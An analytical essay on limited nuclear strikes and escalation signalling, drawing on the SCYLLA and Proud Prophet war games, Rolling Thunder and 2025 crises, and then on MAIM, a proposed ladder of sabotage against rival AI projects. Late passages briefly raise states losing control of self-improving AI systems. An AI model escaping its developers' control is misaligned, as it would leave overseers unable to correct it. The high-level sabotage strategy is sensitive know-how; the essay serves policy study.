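A vulnerable command system also gives the enemy a reason to attack it early. The political scientist John Steinbruner addressed this in "Nuclear Decapitation" (*Foreign Policy*, winter 1981–82). Paul Bracken explains in a 2024 essay for the Institute for Security and Technology that the Soviet Union could have hit Washington, the telephone network and the power grid along with the weapons. This would have forced the United States to reply with a damaged force, making the reply "ragged" and less devastating.

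A hypothetical example shows why this is dangerous. Suppose a government expects to lose 100 if its enemy starts a general war, but only 60 if it starts one itself. It should wait unless it thinks the chance of an enemy attack is above 60 percent. If destroying the enemy's headquarters first would cut its own losses to 30, it would do better to attack once it put that chance above 30 percent. A limited nuclear strike would lead both sides to think an attack by the other was more likely. If the strike were meant to work by brinkmanship, the government ordering it would intend that effect.

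Defenders answer that the United States could keep the incentive low by sparing the leaders who could restrain Soviet forces. Payne and Costlow list this among the 1973 working group's proposals. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter added that the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, was unlikely to let everyone with a nuclear weapon fire at will, because the party's survival could depend on controlling the weapons.

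Schelling offered another reason for optimism in a 1986 interview that Costlow quotes. A government that expected a general war would not begin with a small strike, because that would waste its chance to start the war on its own terms. A small strike is therefore fairly good evidence that the attacker doesn't want a general war.

The vulnerability of headquarters strengthens Schelling's point. If destroying the enemy's command system at the start is so valuable, an attacker that spares it gives up a large advantage, and the enemy can learn something about the attacker's intentions from that. But the government that has just been hit may believe the reassurance and still see an advantage in striking the attacker's headquarters before the next round.

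Sparing Moscow would therefore have left Soviet leaders for the United States to bargain with, but it could not have ensured that the US government survived to do so. The draft of PD-59 also gave Soviet leaders less reason to rely on being spared, because it included options for prompt attacks on Soviet political control.

### How conventional fighting could threaten nuclear forces

The arguments so far concern nuclear attacks that a leader chooses to order. In *Inadvertent Nuclear War?* (1982), Barry Posen warned that a large conventional war could push leaders towards decisions they neither intended nor wanted. In *Inadvertent Escalation* (1992), he described such escalation as something that naturally accompanies conventional war on land, at sea or in the air, rather than a mindless accident or a deliberate choice.

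The danger comes from the overlap between conventional and nuclear forces. A navy hunting submarines that threaten its convoys may also sink some that carry nuclear missiles. An air force clearing a path for its bombers may destroy radars that the enemy also needs to detect a nuclear attack. Each commander would be carrying out a conventional mission, but the enemy government would see its nuclear forces shrinking and its warning system failing.

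This is a particular problem for a limited nuclear strike because the conventional war may continue while the nuclear one pauses. A president might be waiting for Moscow's answer while his navy sinks the submarines Moscow relies on to deter a larger attack.

The problem did not end with the Cold War. *Preventing the Unthinkable* (2022), from the Dutch research institute HCSS, describes routes to unintentional escalation. One is an attack by Russia or the West on command and intelligence systems that serve both nuclear and conventional forces. The Nautilus Institute's *NC3 and Crisis Instability* warns that nuclear command systems outside the United States are becoming more vulnerable, and that a country trying to protect its arsenal in a crisis could set off an accidental or unauthorised war.

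Posen argued that leaders should recognise these pressures and guard against them. Defenders can reasonably build on this. Under the 1974 guidance, planners already had to avoid Soviet warning sensors in most selected nuclear options, and a government could apply a similar rule to its conventional operations. It could also order its navy to leave missile submarines alone. But these rules have military drawbacks, because a radar left standing can help shoot down aircraft, and a submarine captain may not know which kind of submarine he has found. The rules would also have to be in force from the start of the conventional war, well before anyone had decided on a limited nuclear strike.

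### Jervis on what flexibility leaves unchanged

Jervis's objection would apply even if all communications kept working. In *The Illogic of American Nuclear Strategy* (1984), he argued that more flexible plans could not free the United States from mutual vulnerability. Whatever happened in a limited war, each side could still destroy the other, so having more small options would not protect American cities.

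Jervis did not dismiss limited strikes as irrational or bound to fail. In a passage that Costlow quotes, he wrote that a state unwilling to fight a general war might rationally take a step that carried, say, a 10 percent chance of one. A state defending what it already had might accept that risk when an aggressor would not. But the pressure then comes from the danger of general war and from how much each side cares about what is at stake, and the precise design of the strike matters much less. Five successive steps, each with a 10 percent risk, would carry a total risk of about 41 percent.

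Successive American officials replied that not trying to limit a nuclear war would be worse. Schlesinger wrote in 1975 that even a small chance of ending a nuclear war without large-scale damage to cities was worth preserving. Harold Brown told Congress in January 1981 that he was "highly skeptical" that either side could control a limited exchange, but that refusing to try would be a serious abdication of responsibility.

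The strength of this reply depends on whether anyone has already used nuclear weapons. If the Soviet Union has just hit an American base with a nuclear weapon, a limited response with a 10 percent chance of stopping the war is clearly better than launching the SIOP. If NATO is losing a conventional war and nobody has used a nuclear weapon, the president can also avoid general war by continuing to fight with conventional weapons or by accepting defeat. In that case, the low chance of controlling a nuclear exchange is a strong reason not to start one. Ball made roughly this comparison when he recommended relying more on conventional deterrence, and Schlesinger's slogan about suicide and surrender obscured it.

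### What better equipment could fix

Better equipment could address a fair part of Ball's objection. In 1985, command, control, communications and intelligence made up only about a tenth of American spending on strategic forces, and Carter thought they deserved more public support. The improvements he discussed would have helped much more with some of the jobs between strikes than with others.

| Task | What better equipment could do | What would still go wrong |
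|---|---|---|
| Learn what was hit | Put sensors on navigation satellites to locate each explosion to within a fraction of a kilometre | The sensors could not show what the enemy would do next |
| Keep leaders in command | Keep airborne command posts flying for longer | A missile from a submarine near the coast could arrive within ten minutes |
| Reach the forces | Use higher radio frequencies that resist jamming, and move satellite control stations around in trucks | The enemy could still attack the links, often for less than they cost to protect |
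| Talk to the enemy | Set up radio links that don't depend on terminals in the capitals | Leaders might not believe each other |
| Agree to stop | Carry a ceasefire order to more units | One side would still have to accept the last blow |

The improvements would help most by reducing the temptation to strike first. In the earlier example, a tougher command system would move the losses from striking first back up from 30 towards 60, so a frightened government could wait longer. This would help even if nobody ordered a limited strike.

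Governments could also reduce Posen's problem by using separate equipment for nuclear and conventional warning and communication. But missile submarines would still be at sea with other submarines, and commanders would still have military reasons to attack targets that mattered to both kinds of war. Nothing in the table resolves the problem Jervis raises, because a president with perfect communications would still be unable to protect American cities.

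Some observers worried that better equipment would encourage an illusion of control. Ashton Carter thought this worry was probably too extreme, but he also wrote that no amount of money or effort could remove the basic unpredictability of nuclear war. I agree with him on both points. A more reliable hot line is worth having even if it makes some officials overconfident, but having one is no reason to expect the person at the other end to agree to stop.

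### The recent case for limited options against China

These arguments have returned because China is building a much larger nuclear force. *The Lost Logic of Limited Nuclear Options* (Alexander Hamilton Society) cites a 2022 Pentagon estimate that China had more than 400 warheads and was likely to have 1,500 by 2035. Once China can devastate the United States after absorbing an attack, an American threat of massive retaliation to defend Taiwan becomes as doubtful as the Cold War threat to defend Hamburg.

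The article proposes an escalation ladder, a series of increasingly severe actions. If China invaded Taiwan, the United States could first use nuclear weapons against the invasion fleet in the Taiwan Strait. If the invasion continued, the United States could hit air bases in the Chinese military command opposite Taiwan, and then nuclear-capable missiles. It would spare China's intercontinental missile silos and the defence ministry's headquarters throughout.

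The first step has advantages because ships at sea are far from most civilians and both governments could recognise the Chinese coast as a limit. Destroying the fleet might also physically stop the invasion, even if it changed no one's mind in Beijing. The next step would abandon that limit, and attacking nuclear-capable missiles would deliberately cause much the same fear that Posen described.

The article describes several other difficulties. The United States deployed 7,940 nuclear weapons in 1974, several times as many as it has now, so setting some aside for limited attacks now takes a larger share of the arsenal away from other uses. The United States would also have to deter Russia while fighting China. The conventional balance near Taiwan is worse than the one NATO faced in the 1970s, so limited options might not make up for it.

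Costlow sees some evidence that Chinese officials think a nuclear war could stay limited. He points to China's DF-26, an intermediate-range missile that can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, and to Pentagon reports that Chinese strategists are increasingly discussing limited options. The missile is fairly weak evidence of what Chinese leaders believe, because its precision and choice of warheads mainly show what China could do. The DF-26s would also be an obvious target on the third step of the ladder, and Chinese leaders who expected to lose them would have a reason to use them before that happened.

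## What war games and graduated campaigns show

No state has ever fired a nuclear weapon at another nuclear power to send it a message, so the evidence about such strikes is indirect. It comes from war games in which officials acted out limited nuclear strikes, and from campaigns in which governments used conventional bombs and missiles to put gradual pressure on an enemy. Players in a game know that nobody will die, and conventional bombing frightens people less than nuclear bombing would. Still, both show how people respond to a limited attack and the threat of a larger one.

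### Fifty-four weapons in Iran

In late 1973, a few weeks before Nixon signed NSDM-242, the Pentagon ran a war game called SCYLLA III-73 to develop and test limited nuclear options. Schlesinger received the Joint Chiefs of Staff's summary, *SCYLLA III-73 Quick Look*, in January 1974. The declassified file also contains a longer report and a transcript of the players' final discussion, so readers can follow what each side thought it was doing.

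Officers and officials from the armed services, the State Department, the CIA and other agencies formed an American team and a Soviet team. A control group played every other country and told each team what the other had done. In the scenario, set in 1976, Iraq invaded Kuwait, Iran attacked Iraq, and six Soviet divisions crossed into northwestern Iran. The United States had too few conventional forces nearby to save Tehran, and the president asked for nuclear options.

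The organisers wrote the first nuclear strike into the scenario, so the game provides no evidence about whether a president would order one. After that, the teams could do as they liked.

The American team authorised 85 nuclear bombs, artillery shells and mines against Soviet troops and their supply lines in Iran, and used 54. The team kept the strike inside Iran, told Moscow about it as it began, and demanded that Soviet forces leave. It rejected a demonstration explosion over the Caspian or the Black Sea and an attack on the oil refineries at Baku, because it had ruled out options it thought purely psychological or too escalatory. It also put American forces on their highest alert.

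The two leading Soviet divisions lost between 35 and 45 percent of their strength in the strike. The Soviet players were surprised by its size and thought it heavy-handed, but according to the Joint Chiefs, they understood what the Americans meant by it. They decided to wait 48 hours while denouncing the United States to the world, then seize Tehran with conventional forces. They saw no military need for a nuclear reply, and holding back would put the blame for any further nuclear use on Washington.

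The Soviet players understood that the strike was not the start of a general war, and they attacked anyway. Understanding this may even have made it easier for them to continue, because an enemy that had carefully confined its strike to Iran was unlikely to hit Moscow next.

The American team interpreted the 48-hour pause as a partial retreat because they believed the Russians had a history of backing down when someone stood firm. Then Soviet airborne troops landed at Tehran's airport, and the American team fired 117 more nuclear weapons, causing an estimated 18,000 Soviet casualties and 30,000 Iranian civilian casualties.

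At this point the Soviet team thought it had no face-saving way out. It offered a ceasefire and at the same time fired about 200 nuclear weapons at Iranian forces, five American aircraft carrier groups and the American island of Guam. Two one-megaton explosions destroyed Guam's air base and naval harbour. Estimated civilian casualties in Iran, which the United States had gone to war to protect, rose to 500,000.

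The American team agreed to negotiate but also ordered its forces to mine Soviet ports and several international straits, and to attack Soviet and allied shipping with conventional weapons. The Soviet team replied by offering to negotiate with Iran but not with the United States. It began to withdraw from northeastern Iran but kept the northwest.

The game ended there, after its three planned moves. About 370 nuclear weapons had gone off or been fired in five days of imaginary war, and the Soviet Union still held part of Iran.

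### What went wrong with the message

The American demand for total Soviet withdrawal from Iran was clear but very large. One of the Soviet players said afterwards that insisting on it "ended the question of cessation right there". The Americans insisted because they thought that if they accepted a ceasefire with Soviet troops still in Iran, no negotiation would ever get those troops out. But one American player conceded that his team had in effect created its own defeat by publicly announcing a goal that it could not achieve by force.

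The players disagreed about whether a smaller first strike would have worked better. In the final discussion, two members of the Soviet team said the American strike had been too limited. Another thought that a symbolic use of nuclear weapons would have left both sides much more room to manoeuvre, and that a real president would have fired fewer weapons and waited to see what happened.

The strike also had two conflicting aims. The American team had asked for 50 percent casualties among the invading forces, but it also set strict limits on harm to civilians and allowed little time for the attack. The strike was too weak to stop the army but large enough that its commanders felt they had to respond. For the second strike the team allowed 24 hours, and this time its forces used all but one of the 118 weapons it had authorised.

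Several smaller signals misfired too. The Soviet team promised, purely as propaganda, to keep oil flowing to Western Europe and Japan. The Americans reasoned that Moscow could do this only by seizing Middle Eastern oilfields, and took the promise as proof of Soviet ambitions. They also flew a reconnaissance aircraft over Baku to remind the Soviet Union that it had oil to lose as well. A Soviet player recalled feeling threatened by the flight and worrying that the Americans had taken his team's earlier restraint for weakness. Partly for that reason, his team looked for a target that would impress the Americans, and chose Guam.

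Colleagues from the same government made each of these mistakes, and they had about 19 days to think through five days of war. Even then, the Soviet team complained that its messages had not conveyed the scale of its conventional attack, and that its threats to Turkey might not have got through. Real leaders would have had much less time, and their opponents would not have trained in the same staff colleges.

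They would also have had to rely on a damaged command system, which the game did not test. Early in Nixon's presidency the Pentagon had studied whether its command centres could direct a limited strategic war. According to a history that Burr cites, the study found that the centres could carry out a planned attack but were not both survivable and capable enough for anything more controlled.

### Which limits held

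Neither team attacked the other's homeland. The Soviet players regarded Soviet territory as inviolable, and the Americans recognised this. The Soviet players debated whether Americans would count Guam as part of their homeland and guessed that they would not, which was true of at least the American team. Sparing homelands was the kind of simple limit that Schelling expected enemies to settle on.

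The American team's more intricate limits failed. To keep Turkey out of the war, the team moved aircraft from Turkish bases to airfields in Iran and launched its strikes from there, but the Soviet team threatened Turkey with nuclear attack anyway. The Americans had hoped routing carrier aircraft through Iran might reduce the chance of retaliation against the carrier, but the Soviet team attacked five carrier groups, four of them far from the fighting.

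Geography also gave the Soviet team more ways to escalate gradually. One of its players pointed out that the United States had bases, islands and fleets all over the world, which the Soviets could attack without striking the American mainland. He thought the Americans had nothing comparable to hit outside the Soviet Union itself. A limit on attacking homelands therefore suited the Soviets better, although both sides accepted it.

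The Soviet strike on Guam was the only nuclear strike in the game that changed its target's behaviour. Afterwards, the American team stopped using nuclear weapons and agreed to talk. The strike may have worked because it was larger than either American strike, but it also came with a demand that was easier to meet. The American team could accept a ceasefire and negotiations without admitting defeat, and one of its members said that it had tried to treat the Soviet proposal as an offer to surrender.

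### The lesson officials drew

The National Security Archive (2015) read the January memorandum as optimistic about using a few nuclear weapons as a signal to avoid a wider war. The memorandum gives this reading some support, since its first observation was that both teams had behaved judiciously to avoid general war. But the Archive's summary covers only the first 54 weapons and the Soviet team's calm reply, and omits the roughly 300 weapons that followed.

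The officials who ran the game were less confident than that summary suggests. They concluded that any nuclear strike would have to be accompanied by political messages showing both determination and restraint, and that choosing targets selectively seemed the best way to signal. They also concluded that nobody could confidently predict an opponent's response, and that options prepared in advance might prove unsuitable. The Joint Chiefs of Staff told Schlesinger that both sides had misjudged each other's intentions to some degree, and that neither could predict exactly what the other would do, even within a fairly narrow range of choices.

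These conclusions are hard to reconcile. If a selective strike is meant to produce a particular decision in Moscow, a government that can't predict the response doesn't know whether it has chosen the right strike. The officials sensibly asked for more attention to bargaining in peacetime defence planning. Two weeks later Nixon ordered the military to prepare limited options in advance.

### Proud Prophet

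In June 1983, ten years after SCYLLA, the Pentagon began a much larger game called Proud Prophet. Schelling had suggested it and directed the umpires. It had several hundred players and ran around the clock for twelve days, spread over seven weeks. It also involved higher-ranking officials than SCYLLA had. Caspar Weinberger, the secretary of defense, and General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, secretly made the main American decisions through stand-ins.

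The documentary record is much thinner, however. The government has released the after-action report only with heavy redactions, and the findings are missing. *Chinese Nuclear Strategy*, published in the US Army War College's online journal *War Room*, reconstructs the game mainly from the recollections of Phillip Karber, who helped create it, and Paul Bracken, who chronicled it, along with a later article by journalist William Langewiesche.

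In these accounts, the war began with a biological attack on Bonn, the West German capital, and NATO took four days to identify the attacker. A conventional Soviet invasion followed, then chemical attacks on NATO's airfields. When the Soviet army started to break through, Weinberger ordered a limited attack with low-yield nuclear artillery shells. The Soviet team responded in kind and the front stabilised, which was the closest the game came to the result Nixon's planners had hoped for.

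The fighting then spread to ports and bridges across Europe, and to military targets so close to cities that the cities burned too. Each side explained its actions over a hotline, but neither believed the other. NATO's doctrine had three stages (direct defence, deliberate escalation and general nuclear response), and Weinberger's team went through them in order. The game ended in general nuclear war and half a billion deaths.

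Weinberger and Vessey came away with a much lower opinion of early nuclear use. According to Bracken, they had learned that the Soviet side would not simply accept a ceasefire after a limited strike. War Room also quotes the after-action report's observation that signals one side thinks simple and clear "are hard for the other side to understand, even in a game".

War Room's summary of these recollections appears inconsistent in two places. It says the European part of the Soviet Union remained untouched until the last stage, but the targets by then included a naval base and an airfield around Kaliningrad, which was Soviet territory. It also says the Soviet team first answered the artillery shells in kind, but later reports that Karber described the team's response to limited strikes as massive retaliation. Both could be true of different days, but the order of the responses matters a good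 deal.

War Room infers that the American players had misunderstood Soviet doctrine. This goes too far, because the people playing the Soviet Union were also Americans, using Soviet war plans as American experts understood them. The real General Staff had been debating how to answer a limited strike. Proud Prophet shows that one group of American officials expected a limited strike to work and another group, trying hard to think like Soviet commanders, did not let it work. This is useful evidence, but it doesn't establish what Soviet leaders after Brezhnev would have done.

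NATO's planners did not assume that a first strike would succeed either. In the scenario for Able Archer 83, an exercise held that November, the alliance's commander asks to use nuclear weapons against fixed targets in Eastern Europe. According to the National Security Archive, the strike does not stop the enemy, and a follow-on strike comes next. This is weak evidence about how a war would go, because an exercise can only rehearse the later steps if the earlier ones fail.

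### Two games, and how to get more

In a 1969 speech that Burr reproduces, General Richard Yudkin of the US Air Force argued that once a few nuclear weapons had exploded, both sides would feel more pressure to launch everything, but the pressure against doing so would remain stronger. The outcome of SCYLLA matched his prediction, but that of Proud Prophet did not.

The difference may come from what the players were fighting over. Both teams in SCYLLA could lose in Iran without losing anything at home, and they invented their options as they went. In Proud Prophet the war was in the middle of Europe, and the Western side had an approved doctrine for what to do when each stage failed. But SCYLLA also stopped after three moves, just as American forces were starting to attack Soviet ships. With a fourth move it might have ended the way Proud Prophet did.

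Two games are too few to show how much the result depends on the scenario. Researchers have begun using language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, to play national leaders in simulated crises. These games are easy to repeat, so an experimenter could test this by running one crisis hundreds of times and changing only the size of the first strike or the wording of the demand.

War games played by language models would be a poor way to find out what governments would do. Language models learn about nuclear crises from what people have written about them, so a model that bargains as Schelling expected may just have learned to do so from his work. A model also doesn't fear for its children or its army's loyalty, as a leader might. Running one model three hundred times is closer to questioning one person three hundred times than to observing three hundred governments.

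### The bombing of North Vietnam

The longest real attempt at calibrated pressure was Operation Rolling Thunder, the American bombing of North Vietnam from March 1965 to the start of November 1968. President Lyndon Johnson wanted its government to stop supporting the war in South Vietnam. American aircraft first bombed targets in southern North Vietnam and gradually moved closer to Hanoi and the port of Haiphong, both of which Johnson largely spared at first. The targets left standing were supposed to give the enemy something to lose, as they were later under NSDM-242.

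Johnson also stopped the bombing from time to time so that Hanoi could respond. In May 1965 he paused it for about five days, and American diplomats tried to explain why in a note to the North Vietnamese embassy in Moscow. The embassy sent the note back. He paused the bombing again that Christmas, for 37 days. North Vietnamese leaders denounced the pauses as a trick, used them to repair roads and move supplies, and insisted that the bombing stop unconditionally before they would talk. North Vietnam sent more soldiers south in 1966 than in 1965.

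Hanoi's leaders probably understood what Johnson wanted. They had been fighting for a united country for twenty years and cared about it more than the United States cared about preventing it. In the terms of the earlier invented example, the threatened loss may have been 100, but the prize was worth 500. Even if they had been certain of American resolve, the prize would still have been worth more to them than the threatened loss.

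Gradual bombing also gave North Vietnam time to adapt. It dispersed industry, moved people out of the cities and built up air defences with Soviet and Chinese help, so each new step hurt less than it would have at the start. Johnson limited the bombing partly to avoid bringing China into the war, and those limits showed his fear of a wider war, which made a threat to start one hard to believe.

American air commanders drew the opposite lesson, that the bombing failed because it was too gentle. They pointed to 1972, when Nixon bombed the North much more heavily, and to the peace agreement Hanoi signed in January 1973. Nixon's approach was certainly different. In an August 1972 memorandum published by the National Security Archive, Kissinger described the president's strategy in Vietnam and elsewhere as pushing "so many chips into the pot" that opponents would think he might be crazy.

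But Nixon was also asking for less, since by 1972 the United States no longer required North Vietnamese troops to leave the South. The North was by then fighting with tanks and heavy artillery, which needed far more fuel and ammunition than guerrillas did, so bombing supply lines did more to hold back its army. The 1972 bombing therefore worked partly through denial, and the easier demand partly explains the agreement. The commanders may still be partly right, because nobody can test whether heavier bombing would have worked in 1965.

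Hanoi did agree to make contact in April 1968, within days of Johnson's announcement that he would stop bombing most of the North. It had fought through three years of increasing pressure and responded when the pressure was reduced. The Tet Offensive that winter also influenced the timing, because it had badly damaged both the communist forces in the South and American public support for the war.

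### Two exchanges in 2025

In May 2025 India and Pakistan, both nuclear powers, fought for four days with conventional weapons. Gunmen had killed 26 people in Indian-controlled Kashmir, and India responded by attacking nine sites it described as militant camps. It announced that it had avoided Pakistani military bases. Pakistan shot down Indian aircraft, drone and missile attacks followed, and by 10 May each country was attacking the other's air bases. That afternoon senior officers from the two armies agreed by telephone to stop fighting.

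India publicly announced a limit that was easy to recognise, and the limit lasted three days. Pakistan did not concede that it had supported the gunmen. Both governments told their own people they had won.

The following month, the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites, and a day later Iran fired more than a dozen missiles at Al Udeid, an American air base in Qatar. Iran had warned of the attack, most of the aircraft had already left, and air defences stopped nearly all the missiles. President Donald Trump thanked Iran for the warning and within hours announced a ceasefire between Iran and Israel.

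The attack on Al Udeid was a weak demonstration of resolve, because a government desperate to avoid a war with the United States could easily have ordered it. It was useful because it let Iranian leaders say they had retaliated and let Trump say that no American had been hurt. It seems to have persuaded neither side of anything, but it made it easier for both to stop. The calm did not last, and in 2026 strikes hit data centres in the Gulf.

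### Demands, costs, stakes and channels

| Attack | Demand | Cost or risk to the attacker | What the target had at stake | Channel | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCYLLA, first American strike | Leave Iran completely | Nuclear retaliation | Standing as a superpower, influence in the Middle East | Direct warning | The target attacked again |
| Proud Prophet, first American strike | Halt the invasion | Nuclear war across Europe | The outcome of a European war | Hotline | Reply in kind, later general war |
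| North Vietnam, 1965–68 | Stop supporting the war in the South | Lost aircraft and crews, possible war with China | National unification | Speeches, pauses and intermediaries | The target fought on |
| India, 7 May 2025 | Stop supporting militants | Retaliation by a nuclear power | Military reputation | Public statements, army hotline | Three more days of fighting, then a ceasefire |
| Iran, 23 June 2025 | No significant concession | Further American bombing | Very little | Advance warning | Both sides stopped |

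The attacks that failed did so despite good communication. The American team in SCYLLA warned Moscow directly, and the players in Proud Prophet had a hotline. Taking greater risks did not seem to help either, since the riskiest strikes in the table got the worst results and the safest one was followed by a ceasefire. This doesn't refute the theory that signals are more convincing when they are riskier to send, because governments take large risks mainly in disputes where the other side is also determined. But it suggests that convincing the other side was seldom enough for an attack to succeed.

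The demands match the results better. Iran asked the United States for almost nothing and got a quick end to the exchange. India and Pakistan stopped fighting without settling their dispute. According to the Joint Chiefs, the teams in SCYLLA agreed to negotiate once each thought it had won or at least not lost. These five cases differ in many ways and two of them are games, so they can't prove that the demand was decisive.

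A president considering a limited nuclear strike would have trouble using this lesson. He could make his demand easy to accept by asking only for a ceasefire where the armies stood. But he would be ordering the strike because his side was losing, and a ceasefire would let the enemy keep what it had taken.

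## Proposals for graduated sabotage of AI projects

A state that sabotaged a rival's AI project early enough would act before the rival had gained anything that a ceasefire would let it keep. In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a strategy built on such sabotage in the paper *Superintelligence Strategy*. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang then ran Scale AI, which prepares data for training AI. They named the strategy Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, and expected the prospect of sabotage to discourage states from seeking dominance through AI.

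"Superintelligence Strategy" presents Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) partly as a description of the present. It argues that large AI projects are fairly easy to disrupt, so the leading AI powers already live under the threat of sabotage, whether or not anyone has announced it.

### What a rival would fear

Superintelligence means AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics of MAIM, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that a state with sole access to it could develop new weapons much faster than anyone else. These might include missile defences good enough to stop nuclear retaliation. Such defences would end the mutual vulnerability that Jervis thought inescapable, and rival states would have to rely on the defended state's goodwill. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that an American promise to use superintelligence only for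 peaceful purposes would reassure Russia, for example.

The analysts Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney questioned whether any state could get so far ahead, since the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answered that the gap could widen suddenly through an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. A country that started this a few months early might finish far ahead. It might also lose control of its AI systems, which would endanger its allies as well as its enemies.

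All this is speculative, but a government doesn't have to be sure of it to prepare for sabotage. Leading AI companies say publicly that they plan to automate their own research, so foreign intelligence services can easily learn of these plans. Hendrycks and Khoja also point out that such services routinely spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it.

### The ladder

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe an escalation ladder with five steps. A state starts with espionage, to learn what its rival is building and where. It then moves to covert sabotage, using insiders or hackers to make the project go badly without its owners knowing why. The third step is overt cyberattacks. If these fail, the state might bomb data centres, although Hendrycks and his colleagues think this would probably be unnecessary. The top step is wider hostilities, including threats to targets unrelated to AI.

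The lower steps are poor warnings because espionage does no damage and covert sabotage works best when the victim blames its own engineers. An overt cyberattack is the lowest step that could easily serve as a warning.

The largest gap is between cyberattacks and bombing. The Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* points out that most American and Chinese data centres will be on home territory, which gives them some protection from all but the most aggressive attacks. Bombing one would mean attacking the other country's homeland, which neither side did in the SCYLLA war game. Both governments would therefore find a rule against physical attacks on the homeland fairly easy to recognise. Any AI equivalent of a limited nuclear option would probably have to stop short of such attacks.

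Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also proposed ways to keep the arrangement stable. They said governments should make sure the ladder is publicly understood, so that a rival hit by a cyberattack could tell it from the start of a war. Governments should also build large data centres in remote places, much as they put missile silos away from cities, so that an attack would endanger fewer people. Finally, they should develop inspections, perhaps with the help of AI, so that a state could show it was not seeking dominance.

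Building data centres in remote areas would protect the public more than remote siting did for missile silos, because conventional bombs produce no fallout and would mainly endanger the people working at the data centre.

The advice on protecting data centres is more contentious. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid hardening AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. A rival that expected a project to be too well protected to attack next year would have a reason to attack this year. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) instead want to deter conflict by making the whole network of AI infrastructure more resilient.

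During the Cold War, the superpowers protected their retaliatory forces and left their cities exposed. Frelinger and Mueller apply the idea of protection to AI, while MAIM applies something like the idea of exposure. A government could try to do both by protecting ordinary AI services and leaving its most advanced research vulnerable, but that would be hard where the same data centres ran both.

### MAIM beside NSDM-242

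The two policies have similar parts, although the people who designed MAIM did not present it as a version of Nixon's directive.

| Part | NSDM-242 | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | End the war on terms acceptable to the United States | Do not seek dominance through AI, above all by handing AI research over to AI |
| Limited act | A small nuclear strike with clear boundaries | Sabotage or a cyberattack that disrupts one project |
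| Withheld reserve | Nuclear forces that could wait through a long conflict | Further cyberattacks, bombing and threats to other assets |
| Spared targets | Cities and, in most plans, national leaders | Cities, if the data centres are far from them |
| End state | A negotiated end to the fighting | Inspections and agreed limits on AI projects |

MAIM's demand is easier to accept in one respect, because a government that halts a research project gives up a possible gain, whereas the Soviet players in SCYLLA had to give up land their troops already held. But the demand is also less precise. It is harder to tell when AI has taken over a company's research than whether troops have left Iran, because companies already use AI for much of that research and could hand over the rest gradually.

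Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a threat can work without an exact threshold. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems to want to test how destructive it would have to be. This is a good answer for deterrence, because a cautious rival can stay well below an unclear threshold, but it is weaker once the sabotage has begun. The rival then has to know how much it must give up to make the attacks stop, and it would struggle to comply with a demand that only required it to do less than it is doing now.

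Limited sabotage also differs from a limited nuclear strike in how it affects the weapons held in reserve. Warheads on submarines remain as dangerous after a first strike as before it, but a cyberattack may reveal how the attacker got in, which can make some of the attacker's remaining cyberweapons less effective.

The most important difference is that Schlesinger's guidance treated the spared targets as hostages, whereas Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want to spare cities mainly to save lives. That is a better reason, but it means the rival has nothing to protect by complying.

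### What would turn sabotage into coercion

Most descriptions of MAIM describe denial. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, an online summary of the argument, says that states fearing for their survival "may preventively sabotage competing AI projects". Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, restates the claim as a prediction that countries will forcibly prevent their rivals from racing to superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM with American attacks on Iran's nuclear programme, and explain that a state would disrupt a project because it looked like an imminent threat, without waiting to be attacked. They add that MAIM would work even if nobody knew who had carried out the sabotage. That may be true of denial, but a rival has to know who attacked it before it can give in to them.

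Threatening to make a project fail is a threat of denial, even though the wording is sometimes closer to coercion, as in Time's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, where rivals might turn to "threatening sabotage rather than cede power". Such a threat can still deter, because a state that expects its project to fail has less reason to start it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government values winning the race at 100 and expects a 90% chance that sabotage will stop it. Entering the race is then worth 10 to the government, before subtracting the cost of the project. The threat of denial deters the government if the project costs 15, but not if it costs 5.

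This is close to an objection that Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND raised in 2025. In a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, they argued that halting an AI programme would leave a state essentially as badly off as a successful attack would, because it would lose the programme either way.

The calculation changes if the rival government could lose something it would otherwise keep. Suppose the data centre is worth 40 to the government for ordinary work, such as running the AI services its companies sell, and the attacker threatens to destroy the building and its chips. A nine-in-ten chance of losing 40 is an expected loss of 36. This lowers the expected value of the race from 5 to minus 31, so the government should stop.

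However, the government should stop only if stopping would save the data centre. If it sees more than about a 78 percent chance that the attacker would destroy the data centre anyway, it does better to carry on.

To make MAIM coercive, a state would have to demand less than the rival's whole AI industry and hold in reserve an attack that would destroy some of what the rival was allowed to keep. It would also have to convince the rival that compliance would end the sabotage. A state practising denial needs to do none of this, and may prefer to keep quiet about its plans and destroy as much as it can in its first attack.

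In their reply to Rehman and colleagues, Hendrycks and Khoja propose a partly coercive approach. If a rival kept racing, other states would take escalating steps to "communicate rising discomfort" and show that they were willing to go further. If all other communication had failed, an early attack could itself signal that the rival had crossed a line. Nixon's planners wanted something very similar from a limited nuclear strike. Hendrycks and Khoja also hope that the threat would steer a determined rival towards safer research methods, and that the cost of protecting its project would slow it down.

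They are less clear about how the rival could end the attacks. They mention demands for transparency and negotiations, and say that a rival that refused would confirm its belligerent intentions and justify "sober next steps". But a government might also refuse because it feared that inspectors would help the attacker choose its next target.

### A small attack with an offer

The strongest case for limited sabotage is that it can start a negotiation. One state briefly and openly disrupts a rival's project, and privately tells the rival's government what it did and why. It asks the rival to keep people in charge of AI research at its largest data centres, and offers to accept the same rule and inspections at its own. The rival can keep its buildings, existing models and customers. If the rival refuses, the next attack will do lasting damage.

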